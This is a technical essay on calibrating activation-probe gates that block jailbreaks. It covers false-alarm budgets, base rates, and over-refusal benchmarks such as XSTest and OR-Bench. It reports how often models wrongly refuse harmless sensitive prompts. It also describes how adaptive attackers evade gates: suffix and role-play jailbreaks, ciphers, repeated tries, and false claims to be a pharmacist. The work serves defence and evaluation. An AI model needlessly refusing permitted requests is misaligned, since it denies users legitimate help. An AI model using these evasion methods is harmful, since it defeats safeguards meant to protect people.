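The final version, which uses a probe on the model's activations as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Those flags include any real attacks the system caught, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. These classifiers block a response instead of steering the model, but setting the threshold poses the same problem.

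With a fixed budget for refusing harmless prompts, a developer can catch more attacks by lowering those prompts' scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous generation of classifiers, adding synthetic harmless examples to the training data improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is probably because the classifiers became better at recognising the harmless queries used for calibration, which would allow a lower threshold for the same number of refusals.

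A budget can also include several limits. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors streams of prompts for attacks from an unfamiliar source. Its threshold is the lowest that satisfies two limits, one on alarms when a stream comes from a single known source and another on alarms when it switches between known sources. A developer could likewise set separate limits for ordinary and sensitive prompts and use the lowest threshold that meets both.

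The limit can apply to misses instead. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) includes a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them. When harmful and harmless scores overlap, this threshold also flags many harmless prompts. In the invented example, the lowest of 100 harmful scores would typically be around 0.5, and a gate with that threshold would fire on roughly 30% of harmless prompts.

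Any choice of θ implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the developer never stated one. The last column of the table below, calculated by working backward from the cost formula, gives the number of false alarms that one miss would have to equal for each threshold to be the best choice. These numbers and the precision figures assume that one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

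| Rule | θ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 on balanced data | 1.46 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.3% | about 1,140 |
| Lowest cost, miss = 100 false alarms | 2.27 | 23% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 100 |
| 1% false-alarm budget | 2.33 | 25% | 1.0% | 7.0% | about 84 |
| Highest F1 when 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 3.35 | 64% | 0.04% | 47% | about 4 |

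Maximising F1 on balanced data implicitly gives a miss more than ten times the weight that the 1% budget gives it. Youden's J, which Zhang and colleagues maximise, would put θ at 1.50 and implies that one miss is as bad as 999 false alarms. A developer may well want to weight misses this heavily, but should choose to do so deliberately. An advantage of the budget rule is that users directly experience its one input, the share of their harmless requests that trigger the gate.

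### Why balanced test data flatter a gate

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. Consider a gate that detects 90% of harmful prompts and fires on 2% of harmless ones:

| | Balanced test | Traffic with 1 harmful prompt in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Detections | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 20 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 97.8% | 4.3% |

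The two error rates are the same in both columns. Almost every flag is correct on the balanced test, but about 96% of flags in the more realistic traffic fall on harmless prompts, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones there.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions about how rare attacks are, the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and a better detection rate can't compensate. Even if the gate in the table caught every harmful prompt, its precision in realistic traffic would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. To make half its flags correct at 90% detection, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

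A ROC curve doesn't show this, because neither of its axes depends on the share of harmful prompts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when one group is much larger than the other, and recommend plotting precision against recall. For a gate, such a plot is useful only if precision is calculated for the expected traffic, which a developer can do from the two error rates and an estimate of π.

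A good choice of θ can still have low precision. In the invented example, the threshold that minimises cost has a precision of only 6.2%, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. Individual users notice the false-alarm rate instead. If steering always leads to a refusal, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would get about one wrongful refusal a day at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and one every 40 days at 0.05%. Low precision matters more if a flag also leads to a human review or an account ban, since most of those would affect innocent people.

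### Sampling error in a low budget

The lower the budget, the more harmless prompts it takes to check that a gate stays within it. Suppose a gate fires on none of 100 harmless test prompts. The true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every rate f that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where f itself determines the standard error. With no alarms in n prompts, the condition is

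f ≤ 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for f gives an upper limit of

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

If a gate raises no alarms on 100 harmless prompts, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 3.7%, so the gate could still fire on one harmless prompt in 30. With 1,000 prompts and no alarms, the limit falls to 0.38%.

Published results have the same uncertainty. In a test by Lee and colleagues, Hermes 2 Pro with gated steering refused 2.4% of 500 harmless prompts. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 1.4% to 4.1%.

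If a developer picks the lowest threshold θ that keeps false alarms in a sample within the budget, the true false-alarm rate will exceed the budget about half the time, because the sample cutoff is about as likely to fall below the right value as above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this rule on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, with half the points from each group on average and a 5% budget. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

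To stay within the budget with high confidence, the developer has to aim lower. Tong and colleagues work out by how much from order statistics, which are the sample values sorted from lowest to highest. Score n independent harmless prompts, sort the scores, and use the k-th lowest as θ. Let q be the ideal cutoff, which exactly a share α of all harmless prompts would exceed. The gate breaks the budget only if θ falls below q, which means that at least k of the n scores lie below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of breaking the budget:

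P(false-alarm rate > α) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n prompts. The safest choice is k = n, which makes the highest harmless score the threshold. Only one term of the sum is then left, (1 − α)^n, the chance that every score in the sample lies below q. To keep this chance at or below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

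At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 1% budget requires at least 299 harmless prompts, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1. A 5% budget requires 59, and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. With fewer prompts, this method can't guarantee the budget at that confidence.

A threshold set from the minimum sample also misses many harmful prompts. In the invented example, the highest of 299 harmless scores would typically be about 2.83. With θ set there, the gate misses 43% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% at the ideal cutoff. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the developer can let about 83 score above θ and still be 95% confident of staying within the 1% budget. The typical miss rate then falls to about 27%.

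The guarantee requires independent prompts that were not used to build the gate. Tong and colleagues therefore train the scoring function on half of the data from the group whose errors they want to limit, and set the threshold on the other half. Three hundred paraphrases of ten questions don't count as 300 independent prompts. Prompts used to train a probe will probably get lower scores than new ones.

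A small error in θ can have a large effect on detection. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, a published attack that adds a suffix to the harmful request. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that produced 5.4% false alarms, and all of them at a slightly lower threshold that produced 7.6%. The attack prompts evidently had very similar scores, just below the first threshold, so sampling error alone could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or very few.

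### When new prompts differ from the test prompts

A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the prompts come from the wrong source. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this with a logistic probe, the same kind of classifier that Bosco and Srinivasan use as a gate. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real users. They also set new thresholds using ToxicChat. The detection rate is an average over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

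| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, θ from Dolly | Detection, θ from Dolly | Detection, θ from ToxicChat (5% budget) | Detection, θ from ToxicChat (1% budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On real prompts, the threshold set on Dolly produced two to four times as many false alarms as intended. The Dolly sample had only 200 prompts, but the researchers estimate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. The probe was also trained on other Dolly prompts, which may have lowered the sample's scores, but two detectors not trained on Dolly also exceeded the intended rate on all four models. Setting the threshold on real prompts returned false alarms to roughly 5% and lowered detection by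 20 to 36 percentage points, so much of the apparent detection had come from the gate firing too often.

A developer can correct this kind of error by collecting recent harmless prompts and setting θ again. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, so even another product's traffic may be better for setting θ than curated instructions.

Harmful prompts are harder to sample, because a developer can't collect the attacks that people will send next month. All three rules assume that future harmful prompts will resemble those in the test. F1 and the cost rule use harmful scores to place θ, so a change in attacks can make the threshold wrong. The budget rule uses only harmless scores, so a change in attacks doesn't affect its false-alarm rate, but it can change the miss rate. The 25% miss rate in the invented example holds only while harmful scores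 follow N(3,1), and they can't be expected to once someone selects prompts for their low scores.

Elkan states the same assumption for his method of adjusting probabilities to a new share of harmful prompts. The share may change, but the distribution within the harmful and harmless groups must stay the same. A developer can therefore use the method to correct for attacks becoming more common, but not for attackers changing the kinds of prompts they write.

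This matters even when attacks don't adapt to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors only on published jailbreaks, which nobody had tuned against those detectors. On Llama 3, with a threshold set on real prompts for a 5% budget, MTK detected an average of 74% of attacks across the twelve families. It detected 478 of 500 prompts from the AutoDAN family but only one of 500 from SAA.

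## False alarms on sensitive but harmless prompts

A gate's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold and on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the same threshold can produce far more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated instructions. The rate can rise further on sensitive benign prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, which resemble harmful requests in wording or subject.

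Standard tests of science, mathematics and programming can miss false alarms on sensitive but harmless prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured refusals for several defences against jailbreaks. Two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of prompts on the standard tests. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points compared with the undefended model.

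A false alarm occurs when a harmless prompt scores above θ. The standard tests miss false alarms on sensitive prompts because they use prompts such as programming exercises, which rarely score near θ. Adding ten thousand more exercises would only give a more precise false-alarm rate for programming exercises, and few people need to know that rate.

### Three sets of harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues used Alpaca (Stanford CRFM, 2023) for their harmless prompts. It contains 52,000 instructions, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 tasks written by people. One example on Hugging Face asks for a list of fruit to be sorted into groups. Alpaca is a reasonable stand-in for simple everyday use, but it wasn't designed to cause false alarms in a safety system.

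*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings, as when someone asks where to buy a can of coke. Others involve figures of speech, video games, definitions or historical events. The paper also includes 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. A detector that relies on alarming words will do badly at telling these pairs apart.

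Refusals varied widely between the ten types of question. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, but only three of the 25 about public information on public figures. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 questions, and 13 of those asked for private details about fictional characters. Excluding that type, its full refusal rate falls from 6.4% to 1.3%. The rate also depends on whether partial refusals count. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%, often by objecting to a question and then answering it.

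For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound risky. They had the language model Mixtral 8x7B write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless ones that still sound risky. Three other models classified the results, and the researchers kept the prompts that a majority labeled safe. They also kept some that the three models had flagged, if a model without safety training gave an answer that they accepted. The full set has 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench-hard is a subset of about 1,000, chosen because several of the largest or newest models had refused them. One is a question about legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered.

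Choosing prompts that models refuse has a large effect on the refusal rate:

| Model | Refused, full OR-Bench | Refused, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% |

Cui and colleagues counted refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 as a judge on the hard subset. The two methods differed by at most 2.4% on the two models they checked, so most of the gap between the sets comes from the prompts. They consider the full set a better guide to normal use. The hard subset is more useful for comparing defences because they are likely to differ on a larger share of its prompts.

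Some of the prompts in OR-Bench are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the voting procedure let through 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of harmless ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, then 1.8% of the prompts they kept would be harmful, or about 1,450 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse these prompts, so the prompts are more likely to end up in the hard subset and could make up a much larger share of it. A gate that flags them is correct, but the test counts each flag as a false alarm.

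Other prompts have no clear right answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites the view that wrongly refused prompts are inherently ambiguous without more context. The person who wants to hide assets may fear burglars or may be going through a divorce. A developer who uses such prompts to set θ is partly deciding which users to assume are harmless.

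Newer sets of harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in more ways. FakeHarm, from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), has 18 types of harmless prompt, including professional contexts, satire, policy terms and jargon that sounds dangerous only to outsiders. It is meant for training and was filtered to keep only prompts that the target model answered. The same filter would help in testing a gate, because any refusal would then come from the gate rather than from the model's own tendency to refuse. PatchBench, the 2026 test described earlier, comes close to this for Gemma 3 4B, which refused almost none of the test's harmless prompts without steering.

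### One gate on two test sets

Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate for Falcon-Mamba-7B on both XSTest and OR-Bench-hard. On XSTest, the gate added no refusals at all, and the same was true of their gates for two other models:

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts refused: unsteered | gated | always steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 12.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
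| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 11.0% | 69.0% |

In this test on Falcon-Mamba, gated steering stopped at least as many attacks as steering every prompt did, and its over-refusal rate was 74 points lower. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports over-refusal in methods that steer every prompt in a fixed direction.

However, the probe's training data included harmless prompts like those in XSTest, labelled as harmless, and Bosco and Srinivasan themselves call XSTest a weak test for that reason. The result shows that the probe learned to pass the kind of prompt it was trained to pass, but not how the gate treats other kinds of sensitive prompts.

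With the same probe, the gate flagged 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard and none of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its false-alarm rate therefore depends on the test set. A developer who wanted a 1% false-alarm rate could have concluded from XSTest that θ was unnecessarily strict, and from OR-Bench-hard that it was far too loose.

The unsteered refusal rate on XSTest is 12.0% in the table above but 2.0% in the experiment that compared the two test sets, where Bosco and Srinivasan counted refusals by looking for certain words. Differences of a few points between papers may come from the counting method as much as from the gates.

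### What the gate adds to the model's own refusals

Let b be the model's unsteered refusal rate and f the gate's false-alarm rate. If every flag leads to a refusal, a simple estimate of over-refusal with the gate is

over-refusal = b + (1 − b) × f

The first term counts the prompts that the model refuses anyway. The second counts those that it would have answered but the gate flags. For Falcon-Mamba on OR-Bench-hard, b is 32.5% and f is 21%, which gives

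32.5% + 67.5% × 21% ≈ 46.7%

This is close to the 46.3% that Bosco and Srinivasan measured with steering and the 47.5% with a fixed refusal message.

The estimate assumes that the gate is equally likely to flag a prompt whether or not the model would have refused it, which may not hold. The gate would add nothing to over-refusal if it flagged only prompts that the model already refuses, and up to the full 21 points if it flagged only prompts that the model answers. For steering, the estimate also assumes that the push never turns a refusal into an answer.

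The results show no sign that the gate and the model agree more often than chance, as they might if both reacted to the same alarming words. Bosco and Srinivasan give percentages instead of counts, but 80 is the smallest number of prompts that fits all of them. With 80 prompts, the model would have refused 26 without steering and the gate would have flagged 17, with five prompts in both groups, close to the 5.5 expected if the two were independent. With a sample that small, a moderate association could easily go undetected, and the false-alarm rate itself could be anywhere between about 14% and 31%.

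The formula also shows that a gate's false alarms add fewer refusals when the model is already cautious. Suppose two other models had gates that also flagged 21% of OR-Bench-hard, independently of the models' own refusals. Llama 3 8B refuses 69.3% of these prompts on its own, so the gate would add only about 6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B refuses 3.0%, so the gate would add about 20, roughly three times as many refusals from an equally inaccurate gate. If a developer replaced a cautious model with a more permissive one and kept a gate with the same false-alarm rate, users would start to notice false alarms that the old model's own refusals had masked.

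For this reason, it helps to report the unsteered refusal rate along with the false-alarm rate and the refusal rate of the whole system.

### Steering compared with a fixed refusal

On OR-Bench-hard, steering refused nearly as many harmless prompts as a fixed refusal message, even though a steered model still processes the request and could in principle answer it. Bosco and Srinivasan found that steering led to a refusal on 94% of the flagged prompts, which would be 16 out of 17 if the test had 80 prompts. The difference between 46.3% and 47.5% would then be a single prompt. Attack success was 0% with either method.

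Steering below the chosen strength failed to stop the attacks, and steering above it made the text incoherent and repetitive. Even the chosen strength worked only for short responses. Bosco and Srinivasan ran most of their tests with responses of 64 tokens. When they allowed 256 tokens, only 10.5% of the steered responses to one type of jailbreak were coherent. If flagged harmless prompts behave the same way, a user with an innocent question could get several lines of gibberish, which is arguably worse than a polite refusal.

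A fixed message avoids that problem, and a developer can use it to explain what happened and invite the user to rephrase. With this gate, steering did little to reduce the effect of a false alarm, so the number of harmless prompts refused depended almost entirely on how many the gate flagged.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak templates

Some harmless requests resemble attacks because of their format rather than their subject. A jailbreak template might tell the model to play a character or begin its answer in a certain way, and leave a space for the actual request. Someone who uses a template from the internet to ask for a recipe hasn't asked for anything harmful.

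As mentioned earlier, the Falcon-Mamba probe that Bosco and Srinivasan trained often flagged such requests until they added similar ones to its training data. They repeated the test on four other models:

| Model and place where the probe reads | Harmless requests in templates flagged: before | after |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
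| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

In the four cases where retraining helped, the probe still flagged every harmful request in a template. But the developer had to anticipate the problem. The zeros probably apply to new requests in familiar templates, but an unfamiliar template would need its own test.

Retraining failed at one site in Zamba2, a hybrid model that combines attention layers with Mamba-type layers. At the Mamba output, a template changes the activations about as much as harmful content does, and Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that no linear probe there can tell the two apart. They used a cutoff of θ = 0.5 throughout, but changing θ probably would not have helped. Training a logistic probe also sets its constant term, which has the same effect as moving the cutoff, so training would probably have found a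 good cutoff for that probe if one existed. Reading the activations at the attention output instead solved the problem.

RWKV-6 had no false alarms of this kind even before retraining, but a well-known template that asks the model to play a character without rules lowered its probe's detection of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. A low false-alarm rate on requests in templates is therefore reassuring only if the gate still detects harmful requests in the same templates.

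### Whose prompts get flagged

The best measurements of who is affected by over-refusal group prompts by subject. On the full OR-Bench set, Llama 3 8B refused 19.3% of harmless prompts related to illegal activity and about 10% of those related to privacy or self-harm, but only 3.8% of those on sexual topics. The pattern differs in other models. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 53.6% of the harmless prompts on sexual topics and 0.9% of those related to deception. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which tested 21 models on OR-Bench, found that many wrongful refusals involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive topics.

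These figures describe models' own refusals, and a gate can make errors on different subjects. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe on all but one of XSTest's categories of harm, tested it on the omitted category, and repeated this for each category. The average AUROC was 0.95, but it fell to 0.78 for discrimination. A gate built from such a probe would make more errors on discrimination wherever the developer set θ.

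Doctors, lawyers and security researchers may get more false alarms than most people, because their ordinary work involves overdoses, crimes and break-ins. The results by subject are consistent with this but don't establish it, because OR-Bench sorts prompts by subject, not by sender, and a language model wrote them. A nurse's real questions about self-harm may use clinical language and score lower than OR-Bench's prompts, or they may mention specific drugs and doses and score higher. A developer with professional users would need to measure the false alarm rate on a sample of those users' prompts.

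Research on hate-speech detectors, an older kind of classifier, gives more direct evidence of how false alarms affect groups of people. In the studies Cui and colleagues review, these detectors disproportionately flagged posts in minority dialects and associated some identity terms with abuse. One study reduced the errors on identity terms by balancing the training data, without losing accuracy. Another found that common corrections often failed for dialect. A gate that reads a language model's activations could have inherited similar associations, so it would be worth testing it on harmless prompts in several dialects, even if none concerns a sensitive subject.

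### Whether one threshold can serve every group

Making a model stricter usually increases both correct and wrongful refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this effect in safety training, and Cui and colleagues saw it when they added an instruction to be helpful and safe. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20% more harmful prompts and 10% more harmless ones.

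Evidence from comparing models is mixed. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal, which ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and compliance with harmful requests. The models and methods differed, but the newer result suggests that a high rate of wrongful refusals isn't necessary for safety. A better detector improves the ROC curve itself, whereas changing θ only moves the gate along it.

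The invented example from the previous section shows what happens when a developer can adjust only θ. Scores follow N(0,1) for ordinary harmless prompts and N(3,1) for harmful prompts. We now also assume that 5% of harmless prompts are sensitive, with scores that follow N(1.5,1).

| θ | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, sensitive prompts | False alarms, all harmless prompts | Miss rate |
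|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 20% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 2.65 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 36% |
| 3.83 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.06% | 80% |

A threshold θ of 2.33 keeps false alarms within 1% for ordinary prompts but flags a fifth of the sensitive ones. Raising θ to 2.65 brings the overall rate down to 1%, but sensitive prompts then receive 62% of the false alarms despite making up only 5% of the harmless traffic. Keeping the rate within 1% for both groups requires raising θ to 3.83, at which point the gate misses four out of five harmful prompts.

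A separate threshold for the sensitive subject might help, depending on how harmful prompts on that subject score. Suppose the subject raises all scores by 1.5, so that harmful prompts about it follow N(4.5,1). A threshold of 3.83 for this subject and 2.33 for everything else then gives 1% false alarms and 25% misses in both groups. The extra false alarms came from using a single threshold, since harmful and harmless prompts are equally far apart in both groups.

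If the scores of harmful prompts on the sensitive subject still follow N(3,1), the problem is that they overlap with the scores of harmless prompts on that subject. The AUROC within the subject is then only 0.86, and a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate misses 80% of the harmful prompts. Separate thresholds for each subject would protect detection on other subjects, but the developer would still have to choose between wrongful refusals and misses on this one. A developer can tell the two situations apart by plotting a ROC curve for each subject, which requires both harmful and harmless prompts about each.

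Equalizing false-alarm rates and minimizing weighted errors can also require opposite changes to the threshold. In the case with overlap, suppose again that a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand on the subject is harmful, weighted errors are lowest with θ at 3.78. If one in 50 is harmful, they are lowest with θ at 1.77, and the gate flags 39% of the harmless prompts. People with legitimate questions would face more refusals because other people misuse the subject more often. The calculation is correct given its inputs, but a developer may reasonably cap the false-alarm rate for every group anyway.

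Separate thresholds also require the system to identify which group a prompt belongs to. A gate can estimate the subject from the prompt, and Lee and colleagues already fit a different condition vector and threshold for each of five subjects. Profession is harder to identify, because a pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning can ask the same question. A developer could verify professional accounts and give them a higher threshold. Relying on what users say about themselves in the prompt would be much easier, but anyone can claim to be a pharmacist.

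## Why a ROC curve from fixed prompts does not describe an adapting attacker

A ROC curve compares two fixed sets of scores, so it does not account for attackers who choose their words for their effect on the system, such as someone who falsely claims to be a pharmacist. Once the gate is in use, attackers choose the harmful prompts, and they can do so after the developer has fixed θ.

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) trace the problem to what they call the stationarity assumption, that a classifier will meet the same distribution of data in use as in testing. They simulated a login system that combined a face score with a fingerprint score. At one threshold, it accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. When each impostor had a perfect copy of the target's face, it accepted 10% of them, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint,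 about 70%. It still accepted 90% of genuine users, because their behavior had not changed. For a gate that detects harmful prompts, this corresponds to the same false-alarm rate and a miss rate 100 or about 700 times higher. They acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

### The adaptive detection rate

To describe a gate under attack, a developer needs to know how low an attacker can push the score of each harmful request. For a request x, let R(x) be the set of rewordings that the attacker is permitted to use and that would still obtain the harmful answer if the gate stayed off. With s as the trigger score, the lowest score within reach is

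m(x) = min s(x′) over all x′ in R(x)

The adaptive detection rate at θ is the share of harmful requests for which m(x) is above θ. If no rewording of a request would obtain the answer, R(x) is empty and the request counts as stopped, even though the model's own training stopped it rather than the detector.

"Permitted" refers to the limits on the attacker, such as how much of the prompt they control and how many tries they get. A gate's adaptive detection rate depends on these limits, so the rate means little without a description of the attacker. No test can search every rewording, and a better search might find a lower score than the lowest one found so far. The measured rate is therefore an upper limit on the true rate.

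The definition counts a rewording only if it still obtains the harmful answer. Otherwise, an attacker could always get a low score by asking for something harmless, such as a soup recipe, and every gate would have an adaptive detection rate near zero.

The condition also rules out rewordings that get past the gate but confuse the model, because a wrong answer is of little use to the attacker. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often jailbreaks lead to wrong answers. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway and checked whether the answers were right. All the jailbreaks they tried on mathematics got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

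This protection is weaker in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual performance when jailbroken, while the larger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and the larger models could decode some ciphers that Haiku could not. A rewording that is useless against a weak model can therefore work against a stronger one, so upgrading the model may give attackers more rewordings to choose from, even if the gate is just as accurate on the old test prompts.

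The loss also depends on the type of request. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. The condition therefore protects less against requests for a dangerous fact than against requests for a dangerous plan with many steps.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the lowest-scoring prompts also give the worst answers, using an automated attack against the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block harmful requests. When they grouped the attack's prompts by classifier score, answer quality stayed about the same however low the score went. Those classifiers are separate from the model that answers, whereas a refusal gate reads that model's own activations. If the model has to represent the harmful content internally in order to answer, hiding that content from the gate may worsen the answers more. Attacks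 on actual gates can help settle whether it does.

### Shifting one of the two distributions

In the invented example, harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3,1). Suppose an attacker can lower the score of every harmful request by 1.5 and still get the answer. The lowest scores then follow N(1.5,1), and the miss rate becomes

miss rate = Φ(θ − 1.5)

| | θ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
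|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 2.33 | 25% | 1% |
| Adapting attacker, same threshold | 2.33 | 80% | 1% |
| Adapting attacker, lower threshold | 0.83 | 25% | 20% |

When the attacker lowers the scores of harmful prompts, misses rise from 25% to about 80% at the threshold θ that limits false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts. The developer can bring misses back to 25% only by lowering θ by the same amount, and the gate then fires on a fifth of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, lowering θ this far raises the number of false alarms per detection from about 13 to about 270.

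The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.856 and the whole curve is lower, so no threshold restores the earlier combination of 25% misses and 1% false alarms.

Sensitive harmless prompts fare worst. Their scores followed N(1.5,1) in the previous section's version of the example, and the attacker has now moved the harmful prompts' scores to that same distribution. The gate can therefore no longer separate the two groups, and at a θ of 0.83 it fires on 75% of each.

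A real attacker wouldn't lower every score by the same amount, because some requests are harder to disguise than others and an attacker who has got below θ has no reason to keep going. Stopping there can mislead a developer who studies past attacks. Suppose attackers in the example can lower a score by up to 1.5 but stop as soon as they get below a θ of 2.33. About 55% of harmful requests start between 2.33 and 3.83, so all of these end up just under the threshold. A developer who tested a slightly lower θ on the logs would catch more than half of all harmful prompts, but attackers could respond to the new threshold by lowering their scores slightly further. The definition therefore uses the lowest score they could reach instead of the score of the prompt they sent.

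### When the better detector becomes the worse one

An attack may affect some detectors more than others. Suppose that harmless scores follow N(0,1) on two detectors, A and B. Harmful scores are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, but their mean is 4 on A and 2.5 on B. An attacker can lower them by 3 on A but only by 0.5 on B. Each detector's threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| | AUROC, fixed prompts | Misses, fixed prompts | AUROC, adapting attacker | Misses, adapting attacker |
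|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.998 | 5% | 0.760 | 91% |
| Detector B | 0.961 | 43% | 0.921 | 63% |

A looks far better on fixed prompts, but B is better at every threshold under attack, because its two distributions are now 2 apart and A's are only 1 apart. A developer who chose by AUROC on fixed prompts would have wrongly picked A.

A real detector with a higher AUROC could well be easier to evade. A detector that partly tracks prompt length or format, as CAST's may, can separate the test datasets very well, but an attacker can change both without changing the request. A detector that relies only on content may have a lower AUROC, but its score may be harder for an attacker to shift.

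Biggio and colleagues found something similar in spam filters. They compared eight models, using two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, and all eight performed about equally well without an attack. When a spammer who knew the filter could add or disguise a limited number of words, the models got worse at very different rates. Logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary was clearly the best at every attack strength, but every model missed all the spam once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

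In another of their experiments, one setting of a network intrusion detector did slightly better than the alternative on clean data but worse once attackers controlled about 1% of the training data. A small lead on clean data can therefore disappear under a weak attack, though the result doesn't show how often rankings of gates reverse, because tampering with training data is a different kind of attack from rewording a prompt.

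### Repeated tries at the same request

So far, each harmful request has counted once. An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, and needs only one success. If each try independently has a 5% chance of getting past the gate, the chance of at least one miss in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To keep that chance at 5%, the gate could miss only 0.26% of individual tries. If harmful scores follow N(3,1), θ would have to be 0.20, and the gate would then fire on 42% of harmless prompts.

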